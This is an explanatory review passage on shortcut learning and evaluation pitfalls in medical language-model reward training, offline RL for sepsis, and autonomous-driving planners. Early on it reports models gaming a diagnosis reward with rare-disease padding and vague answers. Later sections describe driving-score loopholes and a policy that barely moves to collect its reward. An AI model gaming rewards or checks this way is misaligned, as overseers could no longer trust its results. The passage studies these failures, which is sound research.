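The reward is higher when the list is short and the right diagnosis is near the top. With τ = 1.5, a correct first diagnosis receives a reward of 0.66 in a list of two and 0.50 in a list of five. With τ = 0.8, the rewards are 0.78 and 0.71, so lengthening the list reduces the reward less. The researchers used τ = 0.8 for the initial list and τ = 1.5 once test results were available.

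Models exploited the scoring in two ways. They added rare diseases to the list in every case, and occasionally one was right. They also gave diagnoses so broad that the checker accepted them as matches for many diseases.

Hua and colleagues responded by having the checker withhold the reward and subtract 0.3 when a diagnosis contradicted basic facts, such as the patient's sex. To catch vague diagnoses, the checker also compared each diagnosis with the alternatives that doctors had considered and rejected in the original case, and didn't count it if it matched most of them.

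Here the reward directly encouraged the unwanted behavior, but the researchers do not report how often either exploit occurred before or after the fix. Their comparison of reward designs provides better evidence. A simple reward of 1 for any list containing the right diagnosis led to lists averaging 9.56 diagnoses, close to the limit of ten, while the ranked reward led to lists averaging 7.39. The longer lists contained the right diagnosis no more often (62.4% versus 64.8%), and final diagnoses were less accurate (31.4% versus 38.2%).

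Reward training also improved diagnostic accuracy. The reward-trained model listed the right diagnosis in 64.8% of cases and chose it as the final answer in 38.2%, compared with 49.6% and 30.1% for a model of the same size that learned by imitation. Three language models not used in training graded these answers, and their grades agreed substantially with a human expert's on a sample of 50 cases.

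Some exploits concern only the form of the answer. *Reward Hacking Mitigation using Verifiable Composite Rewards* (Tarek and Beheshti, 2025) describes models that learned to answer medical questions without reasoning, or to put their reasoning outside the required section. Tarek and Beheshti subtracted points for both and report better-formatted reasoning with fewer exploits. These penalties do not check whether the reasoning led to the answer.

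### Changing the facts of a case

Counterfactual tests can also alter written details about a patient. Purkayastha, Bolla and Nandi (2026), in a paper also titled *Beyond Accuracy*, asked six models to make the smallest realistic change to an exam case that would make a different answer correct. In one case, the right dose of a blood thinner depended on body weight, and a model changed the weight from 50 kg to 100 kg, which correctly doubled the dose. Of 900 attempts, 228 (25.3%) were valid. The best model, MedGemma 27B, answered 87.1% of the original questions correctly but produced valid changes for 63.3%. Making a valid change is harder than answering a question, so this gap alone is not evidence of a shortcut.

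The same study added a sentence giving the patient's race and sex, and 20.3% of answers changed. That figure probably overstates bias. The added sentence often gave the patient's age as 45, even in a case about a newborn, and some answers might change even if the same question were repeated without the added sentence. The study did not compare models before and after reward training.

*Reasoning in Real World Clinical Care* (Sivanathan, Nageswaran and colleagues, 2026), a review that argues against letting language models triage patients on their own, describes two other tests. In the first, adding a plausible falsehood to the questions in a 10,932-item benchmark lowered average accuracy from 71.1% to 38.0%. The second simulated 1,000 consultations about headaches. When the models received only 20% of the patient's history, the rate at which they recognized that they could not yet decide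 rose only from 5.2% to 13.8%.

Sivanathan and colleagues attribute such overconfidence to training that never reflects that some medical errors, such as missing a brain hemorrhage, do more harm than others, such as ordering an unnecessary scan. Their argument concerns pretraining and preference training, but it also applies to Huang and colleagues' reward, which is −1 for a dangerous mistake, a harmless mistake or a request for more information.

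### From exam scores to patients

Few studies have tested whether language models' good exam results lead to better care. Sivanathan and colleagues cite a review of 4,609 studies of language models in medicine, only 19 of which were prospective randomized trials with real-world data.

The results so far depend heavily on who collects the information. In one study of real emergency cases, OpenAI's o1 model made better diagnoses than attending physicians at every stage the researchers measured, but it worked from notes clinicians had already written. It was also not significantly better at including the diagnoses most dangerous to miss.

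A randomized study of 1,298 members of the public had a less favorable result. GPT-4o, Llama 3 and Command R+ identified the relevant condition in 94.9% of cases when working alone from written scenarios. People who consulted these models in conversation identified it in less than 34.5% of cases, no better than a control group without AI. These models are now old, so current ones may do better.

Studies in clinics have mostly involved safeguards or selected cases. AMIE, Google's conversational diagnostic system, took histories from 100 urgent-care patients, but staff had first excluded emergencies and a physician supervised every conversation. In another study, an autonomous primary-care system's leading diagnosis matched the clinician's in 96.3% of the 1,094 encounters in which its confidence passed a set threshold. Agreement in the rest was still high, at 87.0%, but the study had also excluded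 patients with several unrelated problems or a very uncertain diagnosis.

In 16 Kenyan clinics, a language model's advice to clinicians followed local guidelines in 99% of cases. The model still made harmful recommendations in 7.8% of encounters, and clinicians adopted them at least partly in 59% of those. Follow-up found no resulting harm to patients.

The most encouraging trial randomly assigned 13,917 people to different kinds of AI symptom interview. Systems that asked a structured series of questions before making a diagnosis did better than those that let the user lead. Their lists of possible diagnoses were also more accurate than those of clinicians who read the same conversations. Poor results in conversation can therefore come from the way the system conducts the interview, which is a simpler cause than a shortcut learned in training. A better interview can fix some of these poor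 results without retraining the model.

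## Treatment policies learned from patient records

Doctors treating sepsis, a reaction to infection that damages the body's organs, decide every few hours how much fluid to give through a vein and how much *vasopressor*, a drug that raises blood pressure. Too much fluid can build up in the lungs, and patients on high doses of vasopressors have more heart problems and are more likely to die.

Doctors have little firm evidence for treatment choices in intensive care. *Reinforcement Learning for Clinical Decision Support in Critical Care* (2020), a review of 21 studies, notes that only 9% of treatment recommendations there rest on randomized trials. Hospitals have detailed records of thousands of past patients, and reinforcement learning can search them for doses associated with survival. But doctors tend to give the most treatment to the patients who are most likely to die, which can make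 effective treatments look harmful in the records.

### Learning without experiments

The best-known attempt to learn a treatment policy from patient records is the AI Clinician, which Komorowski, Celi and colleagues presented in 2018 in *The Artificial Intelligence Clinician learns optimal treatment strategies for sepsis*. They used records of 17,083 intensive-care admissions at one teaching hospital and divided each admission into four-hour steps. An algorithm used 48 variables to sort the patients' data at each step into 750 groups, called *states*. An *action* was one of 25 combinations of fluid and vasopressor doses. The reward was +100 if the patient survived for 90 days and −100 if the patient died.

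Training looks for a value Q for each action a in each state s, such that

Q(s, a) = average of [r + γ × max Q(s′, a′)].

Here r is the immediate reward, s′ is the state four hours later, and the maximum is over the actions a′ available then. The factor γ, slightly below 1, discounts later rewards. Since r is zero until the end, earlier steps get their values from later ones, starting from whether the patient survived. A dose gets a high value if it tended to lead to states from which patients survived, and the policy chooses the dose with the highest value in each state.

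*Offline reinforcement learning* trains a sepsis policy only on decisions that doctors have already made, because trying random doses on patients would be unethical. Unlike a language model trained with GRPO, the policy cannot learn from its own attempts, so if it overestimates the benefit of a dose, there are no new outcomes to correct the mistake during training.

### How severity becomes a shortcut

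Take 1,000 severe and 1,000 mild patients, and suppose doctors treat most of the severe ones and few of the mild ones.

| Patients | Treated | Died | Untreated | Died |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Severe | 800 | 320 (40%) | 200 | 100 (50%) |
| Mild | 100 | 4 (4%) | 900 | 45 (5%) |
| All | 900 | 324 (36%) | 1,100 | 145 (13%) |

Treatment lowers mortality in both groups, yet overall, treated patients die almost three times as often as untreated ones. If the states separate severe from mild patients, training compares patients of similar severity and the policy treats everyone. If the states mix them, training compares a 36% death rate among treated patients with 13% among untreated ones, and the policy withholds treatment. In this example, 469 patients died under the doctors' decisions. Treating everyone would have reduced that to 440, and treating no one would have raised it to 550.

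The treatment reveals the patient's condition, as chest tubes do in X-rays of collapsed lungs. Going without the drug predicts survival because untreated patients tend to have milder illness. The policy has no pretraining and does not imitate the doctors, so the shortcut comes from training on reward. But the reward is accurate, so the remedy is better information about the patients.

Liu, Greenstein and colleagues (2021), in *Offline reinforcement learning with uncertainty for treatment strategies in sepsis*, identified such a bias against aggressive treatment and traced it to states that mix patients of different severity. They trained their policy on 21,189 intensive-care stays. To make the states more uniform, they used *canonical correlation analysis* to find the combinations of measurements most strongly related to treatment, clinical condition and survival, and grouped patients by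 them. In the new states where septic shock was most common, patients with and without shock had received more similar doses of vasopressor. This suggests that the new states captured more of the information doctors had acted on.

Some of the bias probably remained. Even with the new states, the estimated value of giving no vasopressors and minimal fluid did not differ significantly from that of the doctors' treatment, which is hard to believe for patients in intensive care. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that their states still mixed different kinds of patients. By their estimates, 69.9% of the doctors' doses were also worse than the policy's choice, with 99% confidence. That confidence accounts for chance variation in the records but not for systematic bias.

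### Estimating a policy's value from old decisions

*Off-policy evaluation* estimates how a new policy would perform by using outcomes that followed other people's decisions. A common method, *weighted importance sampling*, gives each past patient a weight:

w = product over all steps of π_new(a | s) / π_old(a | s)

Each patient's weight is the new policy's probability of giving the dose the patient received, divided by the estimated probability that doctors would give it. The method then takes the weighted average of the patients' outcomes. Patients whose doctors happened to do what the new policy recommends count most, while those who received something else count little or not at all.

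The method works in the example above if the states include severity. To evaluate a policy that never treats anyone, it gives treated patients a weight of zero. Doctors left 20% of severe patients untreated, so each untreated severe patient counts 1/0.2 = 5 times. They left 90% of mild patients untreated, so each untreated mild patient counts 1/0.9 = 1.11 times. The weighted deaths are 500 among severe patients and 50 among mild patients, out of 2,000 patients in total, which gives the correct mortality of 27.5%.

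When the evaluation leaves out severity, the doctors appear to have left 55% of all patients untreated at random. It therefore gives every untreated patient the same weight and estimates mortality under the learned policy at 13%, compared with an actual 23% under the doctors. The policy would have led to 81 more deaths, but it scores better than the doctors because the evaluation lacks the same severity data that the policy lacks.

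A more elaborate estimator does not solve this problem. *Towards more efficient and robust evaluation of sepsis treatment* (Yu and Huang, 2023) describes *doubly robust* methods, which add a model of expected rewards to make the estimates less erratic. In the example, a reward model that omits severity would also predict 13% mortality for untreated patients, so both parts of the estimator would give the same wrong answer.

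Checking whether patients did better when their treatment matched the policy has the same weakness. The AI Clinician seemed to pass this test, because mortality was lowest among patients who had received roughly the doses it recommended. But the never-treat policy in the example also passes, with 13% mortality among patients whose treatment matched it and 36% among the others.

### The dispute over the AI Clinician

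Komorowski and colleagues tested the AI Clinician on 79,073 admissions at 128 other hospitals. Its median estimated value was 84.5, compared with 56.9 for the doctors, on a scale from −100 to +100.

Jeter, Josef and colleagues (2019), in *Does the “Artificial Intelligence Clinician” learn optimal treatment strategies for sepsis*, noticed that a policy of giving no drugs scored higher than the doctors in most of the 500 versions of the model that Komorowski and colleagues had built. Jeter and colleagues argued that the evaluation gave almost no weight to patients whom the AI Clinician would have treated differently, so disagreeing with the doctors about difficult cases could keep those cases from lowering a policy's score.

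Komorowski, Celi and colleagues explained in their reply, *Understanding the Artificial Intelligence Clinician and optimal treatment strategies for sepsis* (2019), that the no-drug score reflected only the healthiest patients, because the method discards everyone who received a drug. They argued that the AI Clinician's score did not have the same flaw, because if it had, the system would mostly have recommended no drugs. Instead, it recommended higher doses of vasopressors than the doctors gave, and would have had patients in the test hospitals on these drugs 30% of the time, compared with 17% under the doctors.

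This rules out a policy that simply withholds treatment, but not one partly biased toward less treatment. The AI Clinician also recommended less fluid than the doctors gave, as would be expected if it had learned the severity shortcut, although Komorowski and colleagues point out that excess fluid can harm organs. In explaining the no-drug score, they also concede that the weights had not corrected for severity in that case. Either too few very sick patients had gone without drugs, or the 750 states mixed patients who differed in severity.

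They also showed that their model fitted the data. In 2.5 million simulated patient histories under the doctors' policy, mortality was 22.47%, compared with a true figure of 22.5%. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because in the severity example, a model that mixed severe and mild patients would also reproduce the doctors' overall mortality exactly and would still recommend withholding treatment.

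Jeter and colleagues' own experiment was not a fair test of the AI Clinician either. They re-created the method with one-hour steps and 5,366 patients, all of whom had received both drugs. They described a patient whose blood pressure stayed below the recommended level for hours while their version recommended no treatment. Komorowski and colleagues objected that this was one patient and a different model, and that the patient's doctors had also tolerated very low blood pressure for more than 10 hours.

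Jeter and colleagues also thought that rewarding only survival kept the system from learning how the drugs affect blood pressure. Komorowski and colleagues answered that trials had found no difference in mortality between blood-pressure targets, and that a treatment can improve short-term measurements but worsen survival. A process reward is useful only when the intermediate steps are known to be good, which is much less certain in sepsis than in arithmetic.

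As a safeguard, the AI Clinician could choose only doses that doctors had given fairly often. In 513 of the 750 states, more than 5% of the recorded decisions matched its recommendation. In the other 237, doctors had rarely made the choice it recommended. Komorowski and colleagues agreed that the system was "nowhere near ready" for directly recommending doses to patients and needed prospective testing first.

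Some information is missing from the records, so grouping the recorded measurements better would not recover it. Habli, Lawton and Porter (2020), in *Artificial intelligence in health care*, note that electronic systems cannot record certain fluid losses. The software might therefore recommend more fluid even when a doctor can see that the patient already has too much.

### Shorter steps, smaller samples

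Four-hour steps can also hide the order of events. A patient's blood pressure may drop sharply, a doctor may give a vasopressor, and the pressure may recover, all within one step. As Jeter and colleagues pointed out, the step's summary could then show normal pressure alongside a vasopressor, and the system could learn to give the drug to patients who don't need it.

Shorter steps preserve more detail but make evaluation harder, because each patient's weight is a product over more decisions. Suppose a policy and a doctor agree on 90% of decisions, independently at each step. Over 72 hours, they would agree on every decision for 15% of patients with four-hour steps, but for only 0.05% with one-hour steps.

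Sun and Tang (2025), in *Exploring Time-Step Size in Reinforcement Learning for Sepsis Treatment*, compared steps of 1, 2, 4 and 8 hours on the same 18,377 intensive-care stays. They measured the reliability of each estimate by its *effective sample size*:

(sum of the weights)² / (sum of the squared weights)

If 99 patients have a weight of 1 and one patient has a weight of 100, the effective sample size is about 4. Sun and Tang's test set had about 2,750 stays, but when they evaluated their more stable group of policies on one-hour data, the effective sample sizes were only 26 to 50. The highest estimated survival, 97.6%, came from the policy with the smallest effective sample. The doctors' survival rate of 94.1% was just inside that estimate's confidence interval.

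Policies trained with one- or two-hour steps did best overall in that group, but a second training method gave a different pattern. The results are better grounds for questioning the four-hour convention than for choosing a replacement. Many of the policies also chose doses very different from the doctors', which Sun and Tang say may limit their clinical usefulness.

### What counts as a good outcome

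Liu and colleagues added a reward for each four-hour drop in a patient's predicted risk of death. The average recommended fluid dose fell from 485 to 419 milliliters per step, and the share of doctors' choices that the policy rejected fell from 69.9% to 64.0%. Closer agreement with doctors, though reassuring, doesn't show that the new doses are better.

A policy can also depend too heavily on one way of balancing short-term and long-term goals. Roggeveen, el Hassouni and colleagues (2024), in *Reinforcement learning for intensive care medicine*, studied ventilator settings for COVID-19 patients, with rewards for both better gas exchange and final outcomes such as survival. Of 138,240 policies, 17,182 performed well in a first evaluation, but 44% of those did poorly when the researchers changed the balance between the two kinds of reward. Changing the balance is a useful filter, though a policy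 that relies on a severity shortcut could still pass it, since sicker patients tend to do worse on both measures.

In *Learning Preference-Based Objectives from Clinical Narratives for Dynamic Sepsis Treatment*, Tan, Chan and colleagues (2026) derived a reward from hospital discharge summaries. A language model rated each patient's course from 1, a rapid and possibly avoidable death, to 5, a good recovery. Its ratings agreed with clinicians' ratings about as well as the clinicians agreed with each other. The researchers used a Bradley-Terry model to fit the reward to these ratings, then trained a treatment policy on that reward.

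They then asked whether patients did better when their doctors' doses were closer to the policy's. The association with mortality was about as strong as it was for policies trained on survival or organ-failure scores, and the associations with days without organ support and time to recover from shock were stronger. The pattern also held, more weakly, in 4,404 patients from Amsterdam.

Tan and colleagues present these results as associations, not causal effects. Sicker patients receive more drugs, so their treatment will usually differ more from the recommendations of a policy that uses drugs sparingly, whether or not the policy is good. The researchers adjusted for initial severity, but patients who deteriorated later could still produce this pattern. A random policy showed only weak or inconsistent associations, but a policy that always withheld drugs would have been a more demanding comparison.

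### Advice to doctors

A learned policy could be useful without controlling treatment. Liu and colleagues suggest using differences between its recommendations and doctors' decisions as hypotheses for randomized trials. Their system also shows a range of acceptable doses and marks those too rare in the records to judge. Habli and colleagues add that software monitors patients constantly, while busy doctors sometimes leave a treatment unchanged after the patient's condition changes. But they see a dilemma in using it as an adviser, because the advice adds little if doctors work out their own answer first, and doctors who don't must accept it blindly.

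*Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions* (Sivaraman, Levin and colleagues, 2026) tested how physicians respond to such advice. The system compared each patient with similar past patients and recommended the treatment with the lowest estimated mortality, without using reinforcement learning. In an off-policy evaluation on 6,928 patients, it scored significantly higher than the doctors overall. The overall score hid the fact that this advantage disappeared in some of the cases where doctors most need help, namely patients with abnormal results in several organ systems and those for whom the plausible treatments varied widely.

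The researchers then gave complex written cases to 228 US critical-care physicians. Five sepsis experts had rated every possible treatment in advance. The physicians chose an optimal treatment 47.1% of the time without advice and 56.3% of the time with a single recommendation, but the difference was not statistically significant. Following every recommendation would have led to an optimal treatment only 31.8% of the time.

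The physicians therefore did better than the advice they received, partly by adapting it. When a recommendation was poor, those who chose a neighboring dose were far more likely to reach an optimal treatment than those who chose something more distant. However, physicians picked the exact treatment the system recommended in 26.8% of decisions with advice and 8.0% without it, and this increase was not significantly smaller when the recommendation was poor.

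Physicians who saw less directive advice, a list of treatments to avoid, chose an optimal treatment 42.9% of the time, significantly less often than those who saw one recommendation. Several physicians said they would rather know what to do than what not to do. The experiment measured agreement with experts on written cases, so it does not show whether any of this advice would help patients survive.

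## Driving and robot control

Most driving models learn by imitation. Developers train a network to predict what recorded human drivers did next, so reward cannot cause the shortcuts it learns. Reinforcement learning has corrected some of these shortcuts but left at least one in place. It also causes other failures when the reward omits part of good driving.

### Copying the last action

de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine (2019), in *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning*, illustrate the problem with two imaginary copies of a network that learn from the same recordings. One sees the windshield and the dashboard, where a light comes on whenever the driver brakes. The other sees the same pictures with the dashboard covered. Both predict the driver's actions well, but only the second can drive. The first has learned to brake when the light is on, and since the light is an effect of braking, it never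 starts to brake for a pedestrian. This mistake, *causal confusion*, consists of treating something that accompanies the expert's actions as their cause.

The driver's previous action is harder to hide from a model than a dashboard light, because a few seconds of video or a record of the car's motion reveals it. A model trained to imitate the driver can then learn to repeat that action. *Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories* (2020) calls this the copycat problem. Suppose a recording has 1,000 moments, and the driver switches between braking and not braking 20 times. A model that always repeats the previous action is right 98% of the time, so a model that bases its actions on the road and is right 95% of the time looks worse. But once the copying model controls the car, the previous action is its own, so if it starts out not braking, it will never brake.

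Experiments show the same reversal. De Haan and colleagues cite a test in a realistic video game. Other researchers had trained two driving networks, one with a record of the car's recent path and one without. The network with the record predicted held-out human driving better (perplexity 0.834 versus 0.989; lower is better). But when the networks drove, it averaged 6.49 collisions to the other's 3.38 and needed human intervention more than twice as often. The collision counts varied widely, so the size of that difference is uncertain.

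The problem also affects robot control, at least in simulation. De Haan's team trained networks on several control tasks, including Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot, and gave some of them the previous action as an extra input. All the networks predicted held-out expert actions almost perfectly, but those given the previous action either needed many more demonstrations to perform as well as the others or failed completely.

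### How small errors grow

*Open-loop evaluation* compares a model's planned path with the path a human drove in a recording. Every frame comes from the human's drive, whatever the model plans, so a model that only copies the previous action always has a sensible one to copy. In *closed-loop evaluation*, the model drives, and its actions determine its next input.

Canevaro, Schmidt and colleagues (2026), in *DriveMLP*, use a known bound to explain how far the two can diverge. If an imitator's average error per step is ε in the situations that the human encountered, then over T steps

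human's performance − imitator's performance ≤ 2T²ε.

The bound grows with the square of the drive's length, T, because one early error can put the car somewhere no human in the recordings went, and the imitator may then do badly at every later step. If the model can practice in the situations its own errors create, with an expert correcting it there, the bound grows only in proportion to T. Both bounds describe worst cases, and a model that steers back to its lane after drifting will do much better.

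### Planning without cameras

*Is Ego Status All You Need for Open-Loop End-to-End Autonomous Driving?* (Li, Yu et al., 2023) found that a planner can do well on nuScenes, a popular open-loop benchmark built from recorded drives, without seeing the road. The car is going straight in 73.9% of the data. The paper's simplest network, Ego-MLP, received only the car's speed, acceleration and yaw angle and a route command such as "turn left". The table compares it with VAD, a planner that uses cameras, and with a rule that continues straight ahead at the current speed. The error is the average distance from the human driver's path over three seconds.

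| Planner | Error, meters | Collisions, % | Road-edge crossings, % |
|---|---|---|---|
| VAD, cameras only | 1.25 | 1.09 | 3.82 |
| VAD, cameras and own motion | 0.37 | 0.33 | 2.47 |
| Ego-MLP, no cameras | 0.35 | 0.37 | 2.93 |
| Straight ahead, no cameras | 0.83 | 1.08 | 8.62 |

To test whether a planner that has cameras uses them, the researchers gave VAD blank images, which left it unable to detect anything. Its distance error rose only from 0.37 to 0.46 meters. Collisions rose from 0.33% to 0.54% and road-edge crossings from 2.47% to 3.71%, so the images had contributed to safety in a way that the distance error barely reflected.

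A false speed reading affected VAD far more strongly. When the researchers set the speed to zero, the error rose to 6.16 meters. This is weaker evidence of a shortcut, because speed affects where a car will be in three seconds. A good planner given a speed of zero would also plan a shorter path.

The benchmark can even give a planner worse scores when its perception improves. When Li and colleagues trained a simple camera planner to also recognize the road layout, its collision rate fell from 2.25% to 0.78% in turns but rose from 0.40% to 0.91% on straight roads. The overall scores got worse because most of the data is straight driving.

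### Disturbed speed readings

Tang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *CausalVAD*, tried to make a small version of VAD less dependent on such correlations. If other cars brake mostly at intersections in the training data, for example, a planner may learn to slow down at every intersection, even an empty one. Their method sorts the training scenes' features into typical contexts z and aims for

P(plan | do(scene)) = Σ P(plan | scene, z) × P(z).

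It averages over contexts, weighting each by how common it is overall rather than by how often it accompanies a particular scene. The contexts come from automatic clustering, so the correction works only if the clusters capture the correlations that mislead the planner.

The researchers then altered the speed reading in an open-loop test of both planners, which had learned by imitation. The table gives the average error in meters.

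| Speed reading | Original planner | CausalVAD |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 0.74 | 0.54 |
| Zero | 6.94 | 4.80 |
| Half the true speed | 3.80 | 2.84 |
| 1.5 times the true speed | 4.08 | 3.26 |
| 100 meters per second | 18.31 | 6.01 |

Tang and colleagues conclude that CausalVAD depends less than the other planner on the car's own motion. Its error was smaller in every test, but it was also smaller before any disturbance. Setting the speed to zero multiplied the error by about nine for both planners, and the two moderate disturbances multiplied it by five or six. CausalVAD was clearly more resistant only to a speed reading of 100 meters per second, which no car would plausibly report.

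Other results are more favorable. CausalVAD's error in turns was 0.69 meters, compared with 1.07 for the original planner, and its success rate in Bench2Drive, a closed-loop simulator, was 19.42%, compared with 14.18%. It seems to be a better planner, but the speed test does not show that it stopped relying on the shortcut.

### When more information makes driving worse

Closed-loop tests show more directly whether information about the car's own motion does harm. *Diffusion-Based Planning for Autonomous Driving with Flexible Guidance* (2025) describes Diffusion Planner, which learned by imitation and drives in nuPlan, a simulator built from recorded traffic. It scored 89.19 out of 100 without the car's speed, acceleration and turning rate, and 78.65 with them. Randomly hiding this information during training raised the lower score to 82.90. The developers suspected a shortcut and left the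 information out. *Learning to Drive by Imitating Surrounding Vehicles* (Sonmez, Krasowski and Arcak, 2025) describes a similar choice in another planner, PLUTO, which receives the car's current state but not its past motion.

Information about the car's own state does not always harm planners that learn by imitation. In *DiffE2E* (2025), removing it from a planner's inputs lowered the planner's closed-loop score in the CARLA driving simulator. Its effect seems to depend on the planner's other inputs and training.

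Canevaro and colleagues tested the effect of training by giving the same simple network the same kind of human data in two ways. One version imitated the human's actions. The other drove in a simulator and earned reward for staying close to the human's recorded path:

r = 0.7 × exp(−δ / 3κ) + 0.3 × exp(−Δv / 4).

Here δ is the car's distance from where the human was at that moment, κ is how far the human had moved since the previous step, and Δv is the difference in speed in meters per second. If the human had moved 10 meters and the car is 3 meters away and 2 meters per second too slow, the reward is 0.82. If the human had moved only 1 meter, the same errors give a reward of 0.44. The attempt ends with a penalty if the car crashes, leaves the road or strays too far.

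The table shows closed-loop nuPlan scores with and without the car's speed, acceleration and other details of its motion. It includes a second imitator that uses a transformer, a more complex kind of network, but has fewer parameters.

| Network and training | Without own motion | With own motion |
|---|---|---|
| Simple network, imitation | 54.90 | 53.64 |
| Transformer, imitation | 61.25 | 54.76 |
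| Simple network, reward | 78.79 | 90.38 |

The information that slightly hurt the simple imitator raised the reward-trained network's score by 11.6 points. Canevaro and colleagues' plausible hypothesis is that repeating the last action earns no reward once the car has drifted off the human's path, so the policy must learn how speed and steering affect where the car ends up. Disturbing the speed readings of both networks, as in the CausalVAD test, would check this more directly.

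The reward-trained network also scored much higher when other cars responded to it. In nuPlan's non-reactive mode, the other cars repeat their recorded movements, while in its reactive mode they follow a simple rule for keeping their distance. The simple network scored 32.36 in reactive mode after imitation and 86.51 after reward training. After reward training, its score also stayed above 82 when the researchers added significant random noise to its steering and acceleration, while Diffusion Planner's score fell to nearly 40.

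The 54-point gap exaggerates the advantage of reward training because the simple imitator was a weak imitation planner. The best published imitation planner in the comparison, which had a more elaborate design, scored 83.31 in reactive mode. On the 80 official scenarios of InterPlan, which covers unusual and difficult situations, the reward-trained network scored 37.07 and PLUTO scored 49.27, although PLUTO also received reference paths along the lanes.

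A lower score in reactive mode than in non-reactive mode can also have more than one cause. Canevaro and colleagues suggest that imitators rely on correlations that break when other cars start to react. But in the Diffusion Planner paper's results, replaying the human's own drive scored 93.53 in non-reactive mode and 80.32 in reactive mode. The human had responded to the original traffic, which behaves differently in reactive mode. Some of an imitator's drop may likewise come from following human timing that no longer fits the traffic.

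### What the reward contributed

The reward in DriveMLP defines good driving almost entirely as what the human did. It helps mainly by scoring the car in situations that the car's own mistakes have created, which gives it practice in them.

de Haan and colleagues used reward even more sparingly. They trained one network to imitate an expert while ignoring any chosen subset of its inputs. With 10 inputs there are 2¹⁰, or 1,024, such subsets. They then ran the resulting policies in the environment and favored the subsets that earned the most reward. Imitation supplied the skills, and reward helped to identify which inputs were causes. In another version, for use when an expert is available to answer questions, they asked the expert what to do in the situations on which the policies disagreed most.

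*Beyond Self-Play and Scale* (2026) reports that a policy trained on a simple driving reward did better than a rule-based planner in scenes that required interaction with other drivers, but worse in routine driving. The researchers combined the two by letting the policy propose actions and a detailed scoring function choose among the resulting paths.

Better training targets can also reduce causal confusion without any reward. Huang, Qu and colleagues (2025), in *Prioritizing Perception-Guided Self-Supervision*, blame much of it on noise in human driving, such as small departures from the middle of the lane. They trained their planner to follow the lane's center line in place of much of the human path, and penalized plans that overlapped with the predicted positions of other road users. The planner had a success rate of 48.64% in the Bench2Drive simulator, where CausalVAD reached 19.42%.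 Banayeeanzade, Bahrani and colleagues (2025), in *GABRIL*, recorded where human drivers looked and trained the network to focus on the same parts of the image. Their method also outperformed plain imitation in driving tests, and the finished model needed no eye tracking.

### Exploiting the driving score

*DriveMind* (2025) compares its own method with two driving policies, trained with different algorithms, whose reward only penalized collisions. It reports that this kind of reward leads to driving at nearly zero speed. Driving this way was the safest way to earn the reward, which did not depend on reaching a destination. This is reward hacking, and it can happen without any misleading feature in what the car sees.

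Benchmarks therefore combine several goals. *Vault* (2026) gives the formula for one version of the score in NAVSIM, a widely used driving benchmark:

score = N × D × (5 × (P + T) + 2 × C) / 12.

N is 1 if the car causes no collision, and D is 1 if it stays on the drivable area. Failing either check reduces the whole score. P measures progress, C measures comfort, and T measures whether the car keeps enough time to avoid a possible collision. A car that makes no progress but passes every other check scores 7/12, or 0.58, the same as a car that makes full progress but comes too close to a collision. Training a policy on this score alone therefore doesn't favor either behavior over the other.

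Developers now use such scores as rewards. *When the Score Becomes the Target* (2026) covers several examples, including NoRD, a planner whose reinforcement learning uses the NAVSIM score. *Zero-Human Demonstration End-to-end Autonomous Driving with Trajectory Scorer* (2025) shows how strongly the choice of reward components affects behavior. A planner rewarded only for safety avoided collisions but drove inefficiently, reaching 72.0 on a later version of the NAVSIM score. Adding a reward for progress raised this to 82.4. Because the reward and the evaluation used the same score, the gain is not independent evidence of better driving.

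*Driving Intents Amplify Planning-Oriented Reinforcement Learning* (2026) identifies two loopholes that a policy could exploit in a score based on human ratings of driving paths. The score checks the car's position only at three and five seconds, so a path could swerve at four seconds without penalty. It also compares each plan with up to three rated paths and counts only the best result, so a policy could learn to match whichever path is easiest. For training, the researchers checked the position every second and averaged over the rated paths, giving higher-rated paths more weight. They describe the loopholes as possible exploits and do not measure how often a policy would use them.

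UniAD, a planner from the nuScenes comparison, is a clearer measured case, although it did not involve training on reward. After its network produces a planned path, UniAD adjusts the path to avoid other road users. Li and colleagues found that this adjustment lowered its collision rate from 0.62% to 0.51% but raised the rate of road-edge crossings from 1.72% to 7.83%. The usual collision measure ignored road edges, so the adjustment appeared to make the car safer.

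Human designers can fit a planner to a benchmark too. PDM-Closed, a planner made of hand-written rules, scored 92.84 in nuPlan's non-reactive mode, ahead of Diffusion Planner's 89.87. On 200 hours of data from a delivery vehicle that drives more cautiously and uses bike lanes, PDM-Closed scored 80.95 and Diffusion Planner 92.08. Diffusion Planner's developers ran this comparison and attribute the reversal to features designed specifically for nuPlan.

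A simulator can also reward behavior that would be impossible on a road. In DriveMLP's training, the other cars follow their recorded paths whatever the learner does, so it could drive through them and continue. To prevent this, Canevaro and colleagues end each attempt at the first collision. When they removed that rule, the reactive score fell from 86.51 to 79.14. The drop is consistent with the policy learning from physically impossible situations, although they do not report that it deliberately exploited them.

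### Explaining accidents without seeing their causes

Some developers hope that a driving model will rely less on shortcuts if it reasons in words before it acts. Oh and Lee (2026), in *Teaching VLMs What to Say, Not How to Reason*, tested this with models that process video and language. They used supervised fine-tuning to train pairs of models on accident videos. Both models in a pair described the scene and then chose to stop, slow down or keep going. One also wrote *counterfactual reasoning* before choosing, explaining what would have had to be different for the accident not to happen.

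The reasoning made the models more cautious. On videos of normal driving, the two models based on Qwen2.5-VL-3B differed greatly in how often they needlessly chose to stop or slow down. The researchers then continued training with GRPO and with its variant GDPO. The table gives the rates of needless caution in percent.

| Training | Without counterfactual reasoning | With counterfactual reasoning |
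|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning only | 25.0 | 69.0 |
| Followed by GRPO | 21.6 | 67.0 |
| Followed by GDPO | 12.4 | 61.0 |

The added caution was partly useful on the accident videos. Before reinforcement learning, the Qwen model that wrote counterfactuals chose correctly in 45.7% of the cases that called for stopping, while the one that did not write them chose correctly in 21.7%. But in cases that called for continuing, its accuracy was lower, at 45.1% compared with 59.3%. Measuring only the stopping cases would have made it seem that the model had learned to recognize danger.

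Oh and Lee used a counterfactual test to check whether the models relied on the cause of an accident. In frames from before the collision, they hid either the object that caused it, an irrelevant object or part of the background. People changed their decisions mainly when the cause was hidden. After GRPO, the Qwen model with counterfactual reasoning changed 52.0% of its decisions when the cause was hidden, 50.4% when an irrelevant object was hidden and 52.4% when only background was hidden. Random variation between answers may account for many of these changes, but a model that relied on the cause should still have changed its decisions more often when the cause was hidden. Measures of which parts of the picture influenced the models' words also differed little between the two kinds of training.

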